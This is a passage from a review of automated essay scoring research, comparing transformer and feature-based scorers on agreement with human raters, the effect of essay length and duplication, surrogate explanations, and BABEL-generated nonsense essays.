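Results from Ormerod and Kehat (2025), *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, can be used to estimate how much a 512-token limit lowers agreement with human scores. They trained on the same 17,307 essays and tested on 7,421 others. DeBERTa, limited to 512 tokens, reached a QWK of .790. Longformer reached .798, and ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that accepts about 8,000 tokens, reached .790. Mamba, which replaces attention with a method better suited to long texts, reached .797. Two human raters agreed with each other at .745.

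Accepting longer texts therefore gained at most .008, much less than the feature ensemble's lead. The comparison is rough because the test essays in this study were shorter on average than the training essays (343 words against 376), so truncation may have mattered less for them. Wang and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that Longformer and BigBird did no better than the 512-token models. Ormerod and Kehat did not test a feature-based model, so their results do not show how one would compare with a transformer that receives the whole essay.

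The small gain also shows that QWK depends little on whether a model receives the whole essay. Ormerod and Kehat argue for longer inputs on grounds of validity rather than higher agreement, because a model that never receives an essay's conclusion can hardly assess its organisation. Their DeBERTa model, which received truncated essays, still agreed with the human scores about as well as the other models did.

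A second possible cause is the ensemble, because combining models tends to cancel out their errors. Wang and colleagues compared a vote among three models with single fine-tuned transformers. The contest entry they describe in detail combined the votes of five models built on the large version of DeBERTaV3, plus some hand-designed features, and reached .831 on the public leaderboard. That is close to the feature ensemble's .840 and well above any single transformer in the table.

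Third, the feature set included counts of individual words, which made the ensemble partly an n-gram model. The researchers did not report results without these counts, so it is unclear how much of the .822 came from designed measurements.

Other results on these essays suggest that .822 is not typical of models that use linguistic features. Chikake and Mihailov (2026) reached .765 with a random forest that combined such features with ratings from prompted large language models. They aimed to reduce the need for scored training essays, so a lower figure is less surprising.

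Other methods get around the token limit without a new network. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) uses a language model to shorten each essay before a transformer turns it into a vector, and adds 22 designed features measured on the original text. This design can show whether the features add information to the vector, but it is less useful for deciding which of the two is better, because only the features are measured on the full essay.

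These studies give no good reason to expect fine-tuned transformers and feature-based models to differ much in agreement with human scores when both are given the whole essay and trained carefully. Wang and colleagues show that a model without a transformer can match or beat a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but they do not show that designed features alone can do so.

### Reproducing a transformer's scores

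Two models that agree equally well with human raters may still give different scores to the same essays. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, examined this more directly by testing how accurately designed features could predict a transformer's scores. They used surrogate models, which are simpler models fitted to the output of a complicated one to describe its behaviour.

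Students in grades 6 and 8 wrote about 12,700 responses to each of three prompts. Human raters scored each response for Expression and for Conventions, which covers grammar, mechanics and usage. The researchers fine-tuned a separate DeBERTa model for each prompt and trait, six in all. They built these models only for research, and no student received a score from them. Agreement with the human scores was good, with QWK between .78 and .89.

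Next, they measured 61 features of every response, including sentence length, vocabulary, syntax, links between sentences and simple checks of punctuation and grammar. They used these features to fit surrogate models that predicted DeBERTa's score. They did not use the human scores in this step, so the study does not show how well scores based on the 61 features would agree with those of human raters.

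The measure of success was the share of the variance in DeBERTa's scores that the surrogate reproduced:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - d_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - m)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is DeBERTa's score for response $i$, $s_i$ is the surrogate's prediction of that score, $m$ is DeBERTa's mean score, and $n$ is the number of responses. An $R^2$ of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every score, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the mean.

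The researchers tried four kinds of surrogate. Three condensed the features into a few combined scores and then used linear regression. The fourth was a random forest, which used the individual features and averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts responses into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response has more than five sentences, and gives each response the average score of its group as the prediction.

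| Surrogate | Range of $R^2$ over six models | Responses used to calculate $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Six groups of features chosen from theory | .33–.57 | Same as for fitting |
| Groups of correlated features | .26–.55 | Same as for fitting |
| Factor analysis | .43–.86 | Same as for fitting |
| Random forest | .81–.95 | 20% held out |

The random forest did best for all six models, even though it was the only method tested on responses it had not been fitted to. It is unclear whether this is because the forest can represent thresholds and interactions that a linear regression misses, or because it kept details that the other methods lost by averaging. A linear regression on all 61 individual features would have helped to separate these explanations.

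An $R^2$ of .81 to .95 is high, but the surrogate's scores can still differ from DeBERTa's. If DeBERTa's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the surrogate's typical error is about 0.44 points when $R^2$ is .81 and 0.22 points when it is .95.

### Why a good surrogate does not show reliance

A surrogate can reproduce a model's scores by using different properties of the text. For example, a scorer might give one point for each distinct reason in an essay, while the surrogate divides the word count by 50.

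| Essay | Distinct reasons | Words | Scorer | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 55 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 2 | 95 | 2 | 1.9 |
| C | 3 | 155 | 3 | 3.1 |
| D | 4 | 195 | 4 | 3.9 |
| B, copied out twice | 2 | 190 | 2 | 3.8 |

On the four ordinary essays, $R^2$ is .99, because students with more reasons write more words. The doubled essay shows that the scorer does not count words, since the scorer still gives it 2 while the surrogate gives it 3.8. It would therefore be a mistake to take the surrogate as a description of the scorer, despite the close fit on ordinary essays.

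Holding out responses does not solve this problem, because Hemenway and Wolfe's test responses were a random sample from the same prompts, so features that were correlated in the fitting sample were correlated in the test sample too. Their result shows that designed features largely predict DeBERTa's scores on ordinary responses. This is consistent with the small differences in QWK between the two designs, but it does not show that changing any one feature would change DeBERTa's scores. The researchers make the same distinction and limit their claims to the scores that the surrogate reproduces.

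Surrogates for other transformers have failed in this way on unfamiliar input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences such as "([])[]". They simplified part of each network, for example by reducing some of its internal vectors to four dimensions. On bracket patterns from training, the simplified and original versions almost always made the same prediction. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often differed from it. Another simplified version differed by doing slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

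These simplified versions kept most of the original network, whereas a random forest on 61 features shares only the text with DeBERTa, so we might expect larger differences on unusual essays. But Friedman and colleagues found smaller gaps on tasks where many local features contribute to a prediction, and essay scoring may be more like those tasks than like matching brackets. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls the general difficulty the "proxy fidelity problem" and warns that a stand-in may contain mechanisms that the original model lacks.

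### Feature importance, traits and the rubric

Hemenway and Wolfe used SHAP values to find out which features mattered most in the random forests. A SHAP value is the contribution of one feature to one prediction. Suppose a surrogate has two features, length and errors, and its average prediction is 3.0, but it predicts 4.0 for a particular response. Given only that response's length, with typical values for errors, it predicts 3.6. Given only the response's errors, with typical values for length, it predicts 3.2.

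Length adds 0.6 if it comes first (from 3.0 to 3.6) and 0.8 if it comes second (from 3.2 to 4.0). Its SHAP value is the average, 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.3 for errors, and the two values add up to the full difference of 1.0. A feature's overall importance is its average absolute SHAP value across responses.

The feature "cohesion strength" was the most important for all six models, and "response completeness" was consistently near the top. Both depend partly on length, although their names suggest qualities that a rubric would reward. Cohesion strength combines the overlap in vocabulary between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Response completeness rises with the number of sentences and reaches its maximum at five. The importance of these features is compatible with a DeBERTa model that responds to well-connected writing or one that responds to the amount of text.

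Importance is especially hard to interpret when features overlap. Many of the 61 features are combinations of others, and SHAP can divide the credit among related features in ways that give little information about any one of them. A feature can also have low importance because it is a poor measure. The grammar count, for example, checks only certain patterns of subject-verb agreement.

The surrogates for Expression and Conventions relied on mostly the same features. Of the 20 most important features for each trait, 17 were the same on the first prompt, 15 on the second and 18 on the third. Two random selections of 20 from 61 features would share about seven. The traits differed more in how much weight each feature had. Measures of vocabulary mattered more for Expression, and clause length, readability and sentence control mattered more for Conventions.

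This overlap is not necessarily a fault, because the human scores for the two traits may also be correlated. Students who develop their ideas well may tend to write correct sentences. But the overlap could instead arise because both models rely on some general sign of a good response.

The last step compared the important features with the scoring rubrics. One researcher listed the features that belonged to each part of each rubric. The correspondence score is the share of importance among the top 15 features that belongs to features on the list:

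$$A = \frac{\text{importance of the top 15 features that are on the list}}{\text{importance of all top 15 features}}$$

The figure was 90% to 95% for Expression and 12% to 18% for Conventions. Part of this difference comes from the lists of features that counted as part of each trait's rubric. Cohesion strength was the leading feature for both traits, but it was listed only for Expression. Nobody checked the lists independently, and the researchers had designed several of the combined features with the rubrics in mind, which makes the high figure for Expression less impressive.

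Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible explanations for the low figure for Conventions. The simple checks of grammar and punctuation may have missed most of the errors that raters noticed, the list may have left out relevant features, or DeBERTa's Conventions scores may have followed general qualities such as cohesion and completeness. Only the third would point to a spurious cue, and they cannot distinguish it from the other two with their data. Correcting the errors in a sample of responses and rescoring them with DeBERTa would be more informative, because a model that relies on grammar and punctuation should then give higher Conventions scores.

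## Text length and repetition

Both kinds of model can give a longer text a higher score even when its content is no better. In the most direct test of a fine-tuned transformer, repeating the whole text of an essay raised its score by almost a full point on a six-point scale. The test did not include a feature-based model, which could raise or lower the doubled essay's score depending on the model's features and weights.

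### Why longer essays get higher scores

Human scores rise with essay length in several widely used datasets. *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) reports an average correlation between essay length and score of .70 over the eight ASAP prompts and .59 over eight prompts from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of .71 for a later dataset, ASAP 2.0.

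Length alone can therefore serve as a crude scorer. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), a baseline that maps essay length onto the score range reached a QWK of .523, higher than every small language model in the study. Those models had no training on scored essays, and most gave long essays less credit, relative to short ones, than human raters did. This suggests that a scorer can learn a preference for length from human scores.

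Raters may give longer essays higher scores because developed arguments take more words and fluent writers produce more text in a fixed time, or because length itself impresses them. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, tried to separate these explanations using 2,389 English essays that upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland wrote under a 30-minute limit. Trained ETS raters scored the essays. Measured English proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability together explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%.

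The extra 24 points could reflect bias, but they could also reflect writing skills that the proficiency measure missed. That measure combined school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' opinions of their own writing, with no separate test of grammar or vocabulary.

In a second study, 84 trainee teachers rated essays chosen so that length was unrelated to the ETS score. They gave the short essays a mean of 3.11, the medium ones 2.78 and the long ones 2.70. The researchers think it more likely that the trainees undervalued length, but the ETS scores could also explain the pattern. If the ETS raters reward length, a long essay that they scored 3 must be weaker in other ways than a short essay with the same score, so even unbiased teachers would rate the long one lower.

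### How length enters a model

The simplest way for a feature-based model to reward length is to give word count a positive weight. Length can also affect the score through features that grow with it, such as the number of sentences or distinct words. An n-gram model that records which words occur will record more of them in a longer essay. Two features can also determine length together when neither does alone. For example, the number of structural elements in an essay multiplied by their average length gives the word count. E-rater's two structural features come close to such a pair.

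A neural network can pick up text length even when nobody provides it as a feature, although some common operations make this harder. If a network averages the vectors of all the words, repeating the whole text once doubles both the sum and the number of words, so the average hardly changes. Attention is similar because its weights add up to 1. If every token appears twice and position has no effect, each copy gets half the original weight and the weighted average stays the same.

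A transformer can still detect the extra length in two ways. It receives information about token positions, and the special marker at the start appears only once, so its share of the attention shrinks as the text grows. Fine-tuning can strengthen either signal if that signal helps predict human scores.

### Evidence from feature-based models

In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) tested how much two versions of e-rater improved on length alone in predicting human scores on TOEFL essays. The earlier version, e-rater99, explained little of the variance beyond what length explained. The later version, e-rater01, explained significantly more and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. Human readers and e-rater01 showed the same pattern of score differences between native speakers of Spanish, Arabic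 and Japanese, even after Chodorow and Burstein controlled for length.

Length is a strong baseline for such a comparison. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a model that explained 53% of the variance in human ratings using only the number of words and its square. They also cite evidence from an American national writing test that statistically fitted e-rater models gave length even more weight than human raters did.

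These results are only correlations, so they cannot replace a test that lengthens responses and scores them again.

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a general method for this kind of test and demonstrated it on open-source engines from the ASAP short-answer contest. A patent that lists both as inventors, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), gives figures for what is probably the same experiment, with three engines and ten prompts. Adding two extra copies of each response raised one engine's scores by an average of 0.18 points, and the other two were less susceptible.

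The inventors also tried adding up to 30 words from the prompt and up to 30 from an academic vocabulary list. The most effective combination of repetition and added words raised the first engine's average score by more than one point on four of the ten prompts. The added words may have contributed more than the repetition.

If the responses in the patent were ASAP short answers, which are scored on scales of 0–2 or 0–3, then 0.18 points is 6% to 9% of the scale. The engines predate transformers, but they score content instead of writing quality, and the patent does not describe their features. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to what a feature-based essay scorer would do.

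Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, come closer to a direct comparison. They altered ASAP essays and scored them with EASE, an open-source model that uses designed features and n-grams, and with four neural models. One of the four combined BERT's sentence vectors with designed features, but none was an ordinary fine-tuned transformer. In one test, they copied sentences from the beginning, middle and end of an essay and inserted the copies as a block. Other tests added song lyrics, speeches or facts.

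When the researchers added text of any kind, EASE scored about 80% of the altered essays higher than the originals. One of the recurrent networks did so for only 8.6%. But EASE also raised the scores of 83% of essays after the researchers introduced grammatical errors, which add little or no length, so length can't be the whole explanation.

A better test of length in the same study compared additions that made the essay longer with additions that kept its length constant. Averaged over the models, letting the essay get longer increased the share of higher scores by 12% when the new text came at the start and by 7% when it came at the end, but made no difference when it came in the middle. These averages combine one feature-based model with four neural ones, so they do not show which kind is more sensitive to length.

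### Adding length to a neural model

Jeon and Strube suspected that neural models owed part of their success on ASAP to length. They built a scorer from a GRU, a recurrent network that processes words in order and produces a vector $h_t$ for each. The usual next step is to divide the sum of the vectors by the number of words, $n$. They divided it by $\bar{n}$, the average essay length for the prompt:

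$$\frac{1}{\bar{n}}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t = \frac{n}{\bar{n}}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\right)$$

The result is the usual average multiplied by the essay's relative length. If an essay is half the average length, its vector is half as large as it would otherwise be, and the scoring layer can use the difference. The researchers made the same change to a model based on XLNet, a pretrained transformer that accepts texts of any length. They do not say whether they fine-tuned XLNet's own weights.

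| Model | ASAP, QWK | TOEFL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, usual average | .736 | 64.2% |
| GRU, scaled by length | .766 | 64.0% |
| GRU, scaled by length, with content feature | .772 | 66.9% |
| XLNet, usual average | .766 | 71.9% |
| XLNet, scaled by length | .767 | 71.8% |
| XLNet, scaled by length, with content feature | .786 | 72.8% |

On ASAP, the length adjustment brought the simple GRU to .764, level with the best previous neural model in Jeon and Strube's comparison. The adjustment did not help on TOEFL, and they attribute this to the weaker correlation between length and scores there. TOEFL essays also vary less in length, so relative length is less informative.

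The ASAP gain is less convincing when broken down by prompt. About 70% of it comes from prompt 8, where QWK rose from .536 to .706. Without that prompt, the mean rises only from .764 to .775. Prompt 8 has the weakest correlation between length and scores, so a model that had simply learned to reward length should not have gained most there. Prompt 8's essays are also by far the longest, and ordinary averaging may have worked badly on them for some other reason.

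The adjustment made almost no difference for XLNet on either dataset. The model may already have had the length information, or it may not have needed it. QWK cannot distinguish between the two.

To counter the influence of length, Jeon and Strube gave the model a measure of content. They divided the training essays into low, middle and high scorers and calculated how often each group used each word. They then compared these frequencies with those in the new essay, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

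$$KL(p,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of word $x$ in the group's essays and $q(x)$ is its share in the new essay. A smaller divergence means more similar vocabulary. Suppose high-scoring essays use three words in the proportions .5, .3 and .2. An essay with proportions of .5, .25 and .25 has a divergence of about .01, and one with .8, .1 and .1 has a divergence of about .23. The model received three divergences, one for each group.

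This improved agreement on both datasets but does not show that the model relied less on length. Jeon and Strube added the three values to the vector they had already scaled by length, so the length information was still available. Repeating an essay in full would not change the proportions of its words, so the new feature could not detect that the repeated text added nothing. The researchers did not test the final model on lengthened essays.

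### Duplicated essays scored by DeBERTa

Ravindran and Choi (2025) lengthened essays in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*. They fine-tuned the base version of DeBERTaV3 on 15,528 essays from PERSUADE 2.0 and tested it on another 10,356. The model used the special marker's vector to predict scores from 1 to 6, and its QWK was .87.

They then altered the test essays in seven ways. Two of the edits made the essay appear two or three times in a row. One shuffled the words, and another reordered the segments between line breaks. The table shows the mean score change for all essays and for essays at each human score.

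| Edit | All | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | +0.93 | +0.82 | +0.91 | +0.99 | +1.04 | +0.78 | +0.27 |
| Three copies | +1.28 | +1.12 | +1.42 | +1.49 | +1.33 | +0.71 | +0.01 |
| Words shuffled | −2.10 | −0.39 | −1.08 | −1.86 | −2.69 | −3.59 | −4.29 |
| Segments reordered | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

After rounding, nearly 80% of the doubled essays gained at least one point, and about 10% gained two. Of the tripled essays, about 50% gained one point and 40% gained two. The effect of doubling was very consistent. The score changes had a standard deviation of 0.3, and $d_z$ was about 3.1.

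A student who tries this on a weak or average essay would therefore almost always benefit. Human readers generally disapprove of repetition. In a survey of 200 people by Kabra and colleagues, 71.6% scored an essay lower after the researchers repeated some of its sentences, and 13.6% scored it higher.

Essays with a human score of 6 gained little, as expected near the top of the scale. But the limit of the scale does not explain why adding a third copy lowered the mean, by 0.07 for essays with a human score of 5 and by 0.26 for those with a 6. The best essays are probably also the longest, so tripling them may have produced texts far longer than those in the training data.

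The shuffled essays show that the model does more than count words. Shuffling keeps every word, yet it brought even the best essays close to the bottom of the scale. Length seems to raise scores only when the text is readable.

Reordering the segments had almost no effect, which Ravindran and Choi take as a sign that the model may largely ignore the order of an argument. But the edit was mild, because it moved whole blocks of text and would have left an essay without line breaks unchanged.

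The other three edits added vocabulary at the end of the essay. Adding ten words typical of good essays, such as "dependence" and "theatre", lowered scores by an average of 0.09. The researchers sampled these from the 100 words with the highest ratio of likelihood in essays scored 4 to 6 to likelihood in essays scored 1 to 3. Adding ten words typical of weak essays, mostly misspellings, lowered scores by 0.13, and adding a paragraph of three abstract, off-topic sentences lowered them by 0.05. None of these edits changed the mean score by more than 0.17 points at any score level.

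These small changes are compatible with the large effect of duplication. If doubling a 400-word essay adds 0.93 points, the gain is about 0.002 points per word. At that rate, the 26-word abstract paragraph would add 0.06 points, which a slight penalty for irrelevance could cancel.

### What the duplication result shows

The experiment shows that duplicating an essay raises this model's score, but it does not show that length alone is responsible, because a duplicated essay also has twice as many claims, examples and concluding sentences. A model that added up evidence of good writing without checking for repetition would also score the duplicated essay higher.

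DeBERTa's training data gave it little basis for distinguishing more text from more new content. Students who write twice as much usually have more to say, and few if any submit the same essay twice in one document. Rewarding length would therefore fit the training scores about as well as rewarding new content. Duplicated essays are a case of distribution shift, a difference between the texts a model was trained on and those it later scores.

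The same gap in the training data affects a feature-based model, but there we can calculate the consequences. As an example, an invented linear model scores a 300-word essay that averages 15 words per sentence and has two errors per 100 words. The essay has 150 distinct words, so its type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) is .50. The table shows what each measurement contributes to the score.

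| Measurement | Weight | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Number of words | 0.004 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Words per sentence | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Type-token ratio | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Errors per 100 words | −0.15 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sum | | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

Doubling the essay doubles the word count, which adds 1.2 points. It halves the type-token ratio, which takes away 0.5. The other measurements stay the same, so the score rises by 0.7. In general, for an essay of $n$ words with a type-token ratio of $t$, making $k$ copies changes the score by

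$$\Delta_k = w_L\,n\,(k-1) - w_T\,t\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where $w_L$ is the weight of the word count and $w_T$ the weight of the type-token ratio. If $w_T$ were 6 instead of 2, two copies would lower the score by 0.3, but three would raise it by 0.4. The penalty can never exceed $w_T\,t$, whereas the reward for length grows with every copy. As long as the word count has a positive weight and no upper limit, enough copies will always raise the score.

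Without a word count, the same model would lower the score of every duplicated essay. But the type-token ratio normally falls as essays get longer, because common words recur. A regression fitted without a word count might therefore give the ratio a negative weight, and duplication would then raise the score. Most of e-rater's ten features are rates, averages or comparisons of vocabulary, which copying would hardly change. According to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), ETS also made later versions flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human raters.

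Many designers use the logarithm of the word count, so each extra word matters less than the last. Tripling an essay's length then adds 1.58 times as much as doubling it, rather than twice as much, as with a plain word count. For DeBERTa, the ratio was 1.56 for essays with a human score of 2 and 1.51 for those with a score of 3. The top of the scale constrains these essays less than higher-scoring ones. On these essays, the transformer behaved much like a feature-based model with a logarithmic length feature, although this does not mean that it computes one.

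We therefore can't conclude from Ravindran and Choi's results that fine-tuned transformers are more vulnerable to duplication than feature-based models. They tested only one transformer and describe the study as preliminary. Duplication also doesn't raise scores in every system. In the language-model system that Walsh and Ivan tested, duplicating short responses lowered the mean score from 3.11 to 2.82. A fair comparison would train a transformer and a feature-based model on the same PERSUADE essays and test both on the same duplicates. It would also test both on essays lengthened by the same amount with new text that has no substance, to separate the effect of length from that of repeating good material.

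## Nonsense, shuffled words and out-of-place vocabulary

Researchers have tested scoring models on text with no real content, such as grammatical nonsense, shuffled words and random strings of letters, and models of every kind have given some of it good scores. In the most direct comparison of essay scorers, nonsense and shuffled words misled BERT more than they misled an older engine. But the fine-tuned DeBERTa that rewarded duplicated essays penalised shuffled words heavily.

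### BABEL essays and e-rater

In 2014, Les Perelman, a writing researcher and critic of automated scoring, used a program called BABEL to show that e-rater gave high scores to nonsense. The user enters a few keywords, and BABEL assembles an essay of grammatical sentences full of long, rare words. One of its sentences is "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" According to Kabra and colleagues, e-rater consistently gave such essays a 5 or 6 on a six-point scale. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) mentions another generated essay that received top scores from a different commercial program, Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor.

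Researchers at ETS repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 essays for 100 prompts from five writing tasks in tests of graduate admission, teacher training and English proficiency. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or 5, and none triggered its warnings about unusual responses. The 2016 version had new features for discourse coherence, overall grammaticality and the use of source material. It gave many more of the essays a 3 on three tasks, but its scores hardly changed on the other two.

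To find out why, the researchers compared the BABEL essays with genuine essays that had similar e-rater scores. For each feature, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, at any value of the feature, between the shares of the two groups that fall below that value. It is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if their ranges do not overlap.

| Feature | Statistic, range over five tasks |
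|---|---|
| Vocabulary sophistication | 1.00 |
| Overall grammaticality | .97–1.00 |
| Word length | .97–.99 |
| Grammar errors | .75–.93 |
| Discourse coherence | .22–.88 |
| Organisation | .39–.77 |
| Mechanics errors, such as spelling | .21–.37 |

The BABEL essays had vocabulary unlike any normal essay's, but a linear formula cannot flag abnormal values and weights them like any others. Suppose genuine essays range from 1 to 5 on a vocabulary measure, and each point adds 0.3 to the score. If the designers set no upper limit, an essay with a value of 10 gets 1.5 points more than the genuine essay with the most advanced vocabulary.

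The coherence feature relies on transition words and chains of related words, and BABEL essays contain plenty of transitions. On one task, the feature's values for nonsense essays and genuine essays largely overlapped.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more direct measure of whether an essay's words belong together. They represented each content word in the essay by a vector learned from news text, and averaged the similarity of all pairs. BABEL essays averaged between .092 and .096 on the five tasks, and genuine essays between .103 and .135. The two groups hardly overlapped on four of the tasks, but did so considerably on the fifth, in which students summarised two sources.

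The study's main result was a detector, a random forest that uses e-rater's existing features. It separated 41,260 BABEL and genuine test essays without error. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real tests. (The abstract gives 76, the number for one task.) Human raters had scored all but one of the flagged essays 1 or 0 or marked them as unscorable. The vocabulary feature alone separates the BABEL and genuine essays almost completely, which makes the perfect accuracy less impressive. The detector recognises the style of one generator, and Cahill and colleagues note that essays with only some nonsense in them would be harder to identify.

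Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student could use the generator during a test. He had built the generator to show that students could get a high score on even an incoherent essay by including the measurable features that stand in for quality. He argued that test-preparation companies already know e-rater's weaknesses and teach students to exploit them, and that the new version still seems to reward nonsense that uses complex vocabulary.

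The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about the remedy. Cahill and colleagues also think a student is unlikely to produce such text in a test, and they found that the 2016 version still overscored it. Perelman concludes that the technology is unsuitable for high-stakes writing tests, while the ETS researchers want to add detectors and better features. They also point out that on the GRE and TOEFL, ETS sends an essay to more human raters if e-rater's score is far from the first rater's, and then typically discards the e-rater score.

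For actual students, it matters more whether a small amount of inflated vocabulary helps. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Bejar, Flor, Futagi and Ramineni, who replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. This suggests that a few memorised synonyms rarely raise a score, but 5% is only 15 words in a 300-word essay. The experiment also did not test whole passages of impressive but empty prose, which are part of Perelman's concern and which a student could memorise.

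### BABEL essays and other models

Kabra and colleagues tested EASE and the four neural models in their study on BABEL essays made with keywords from the ASAP prompts. The table shows the essays' average scores as positions on each prompt's scale, from 0% (the lowest possible score) to 100% (the highest).

| Model | Mean over eight prompts | Range over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| EASE (designed features and n-grams) | 65% | 30–80% |
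| LSTM-MoT, a recurrent network | 45% | 30–57% |
| SkipFlow, a recurrent network | 34% | 20–40% |
| Memory network, which compares an essay with stored examples | 81% | 60–100% |
| BERT sentence vectors and designed features | 92% | 87–97% |

All of these scores should be at or near zero. The two recurrent networks did better than EASE, and the other two neural models did worse, so the results don't favour either neural or feature-based scoring in general.

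The BERT hybrid's high scores for BABEL essays are surprising because its developers had tried to teach it coherence and relevance, using essays with reordered paragraphs and essays on the wrong topic. BABEL essays may have passed as relevant because they contain keywords from the prompt. The model combines BERT's vectors with designed features, so the high scores could come from either.

The five models' scores don't seem to have depended on whether added material was relevant. Song lyrics, speeches and encyclopedia sentences on other subjects had much the same effect as encyclopedia sentences about the essay's topic. In the survey of human raters, 92% of people lowered the score of an essay with added song lyrics.

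Across all kinds of additions, EASE raised most scores, but by an average of only 12% of the scale. The memory network raised about half of the scores, by an average of about 30%, and lowered the rest. A comparison based only on the share of essays whose scores rose would make EASE look much worse than the memory network, even though EASE's mistakes were smaller.

Kabra and colleagues consider LSTM-MoT the most robust of the five models because it lowered the scores of 91% of essays after additions, 91% after deletions and 89% after changes to grammar, vocabulary or sentence order. But these figures are so similar that the model may have lowered the score of any altered essay, whether or not the edit made it worse. The study had no harmless edit as a control to test this. LSTM-MoT also gave BABEL essays nearly half marks.

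### BERT and a classical engine compared

In 2020, Sue Lottridge, Ben Godek and Milan Patel tested BERT and a classical engine on the same kinds of gaming. Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari summarise the results in their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's book. BERT was more susceptible than the classical engine to three kinds of text, and gave them higher scores than they deserved:

- essays with shuffled words
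- nonsense essays on the right topic, written in complex language
- off-topic essays.

BERT did better on duplicated essays. The summary gives only the direction of these differences, so they could be large or small.

A neural model can use word order without learning to penalise bad order, because shuffled essays, like duplicated ones, are missing from the training data. Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari had expected that using word order might protect a neural model against at least some gaming.

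The classical engine's advantage probably depends on its features. In the chapter's own experiments, "classical" means writing features combined with latent semantic analysis, which represents a text using patterns in which words tend to occur together and, like simple word counts, ignores their order. If the 2020 engine had a similar design, any protection against shuffling must have come from features such as grammar checks, which would find many errors in a shuffled sentence.

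The duplication result doesn't necessarily contradict the large gains that Ravindran and Choi found with DeBERTa, because Lottridge and colleagues compared BERT with another engine. A BERT model can gain a lot from duplication and still gain less than the other engine. Truncation may also have reduced BERT's gain by cutting off most of the second copy of a long essay.

The results for shuffled words are harder to reconcile. Ravindran and Choi's DeBERTa gave shuffled essays much lower scores, so a fine-tuned transformer can be highly sensitive to word order. This may be because DeBERTa represents word positions differently from BERT, or because Ravindran and Choi trained it on more than 15,000 essays, but no experiment has separated the two explanations.

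### Which words the scores depend on

To try to explain why models accept altered text, Singla and colleagues calculated how much each word contributes to a score. They studied three neural models: SkipFlow, a memory network and the BERT-based scorer described earlier, which appears to use BERT without fine-tuning. They did not test a feature-based model, whose weights already show what each measurement contributes.

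Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an empty text $b$ and gradually turns it into the actual text $x$. Along the way, it adds up how much the score $F$ changes because of each word:

$$IG_i(x,b) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the empty text) to 1 (the full text). The result for each word is called its attribution, and the attributions of all words add up to the difference between the scores of the full text and the empty text.

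Suppose a model scores essays on the presence of two words. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first word is present and 0 if not, define $x_2$ the same way for the second word, and let the score be $F = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$. An essay with both words scores 3. The first word is worth 2 points by itself, and the third point requires both words. Integrated gradients splits that point equally, so the attributions are 2.5 and 0.5. Attributions can therefore include effects of context without separating them from the effects of individual words, and one has to alter the text to find out whether context matters.

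Singla and colleagues did both. The table shows where the attributions fell for one sample essay and how much scores changed after two kinds of edit. For the second edit, the researchers substituted similar words for the 10% of words with the highest attributions and the 10% with the lowest.

| | SkipFlow | Memory network | BERT-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of attributions | First 30% of the essay | Whole essay | Mostly start and end markers |
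| Score change, sentences shuffled | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Score change, words replaced | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3% |

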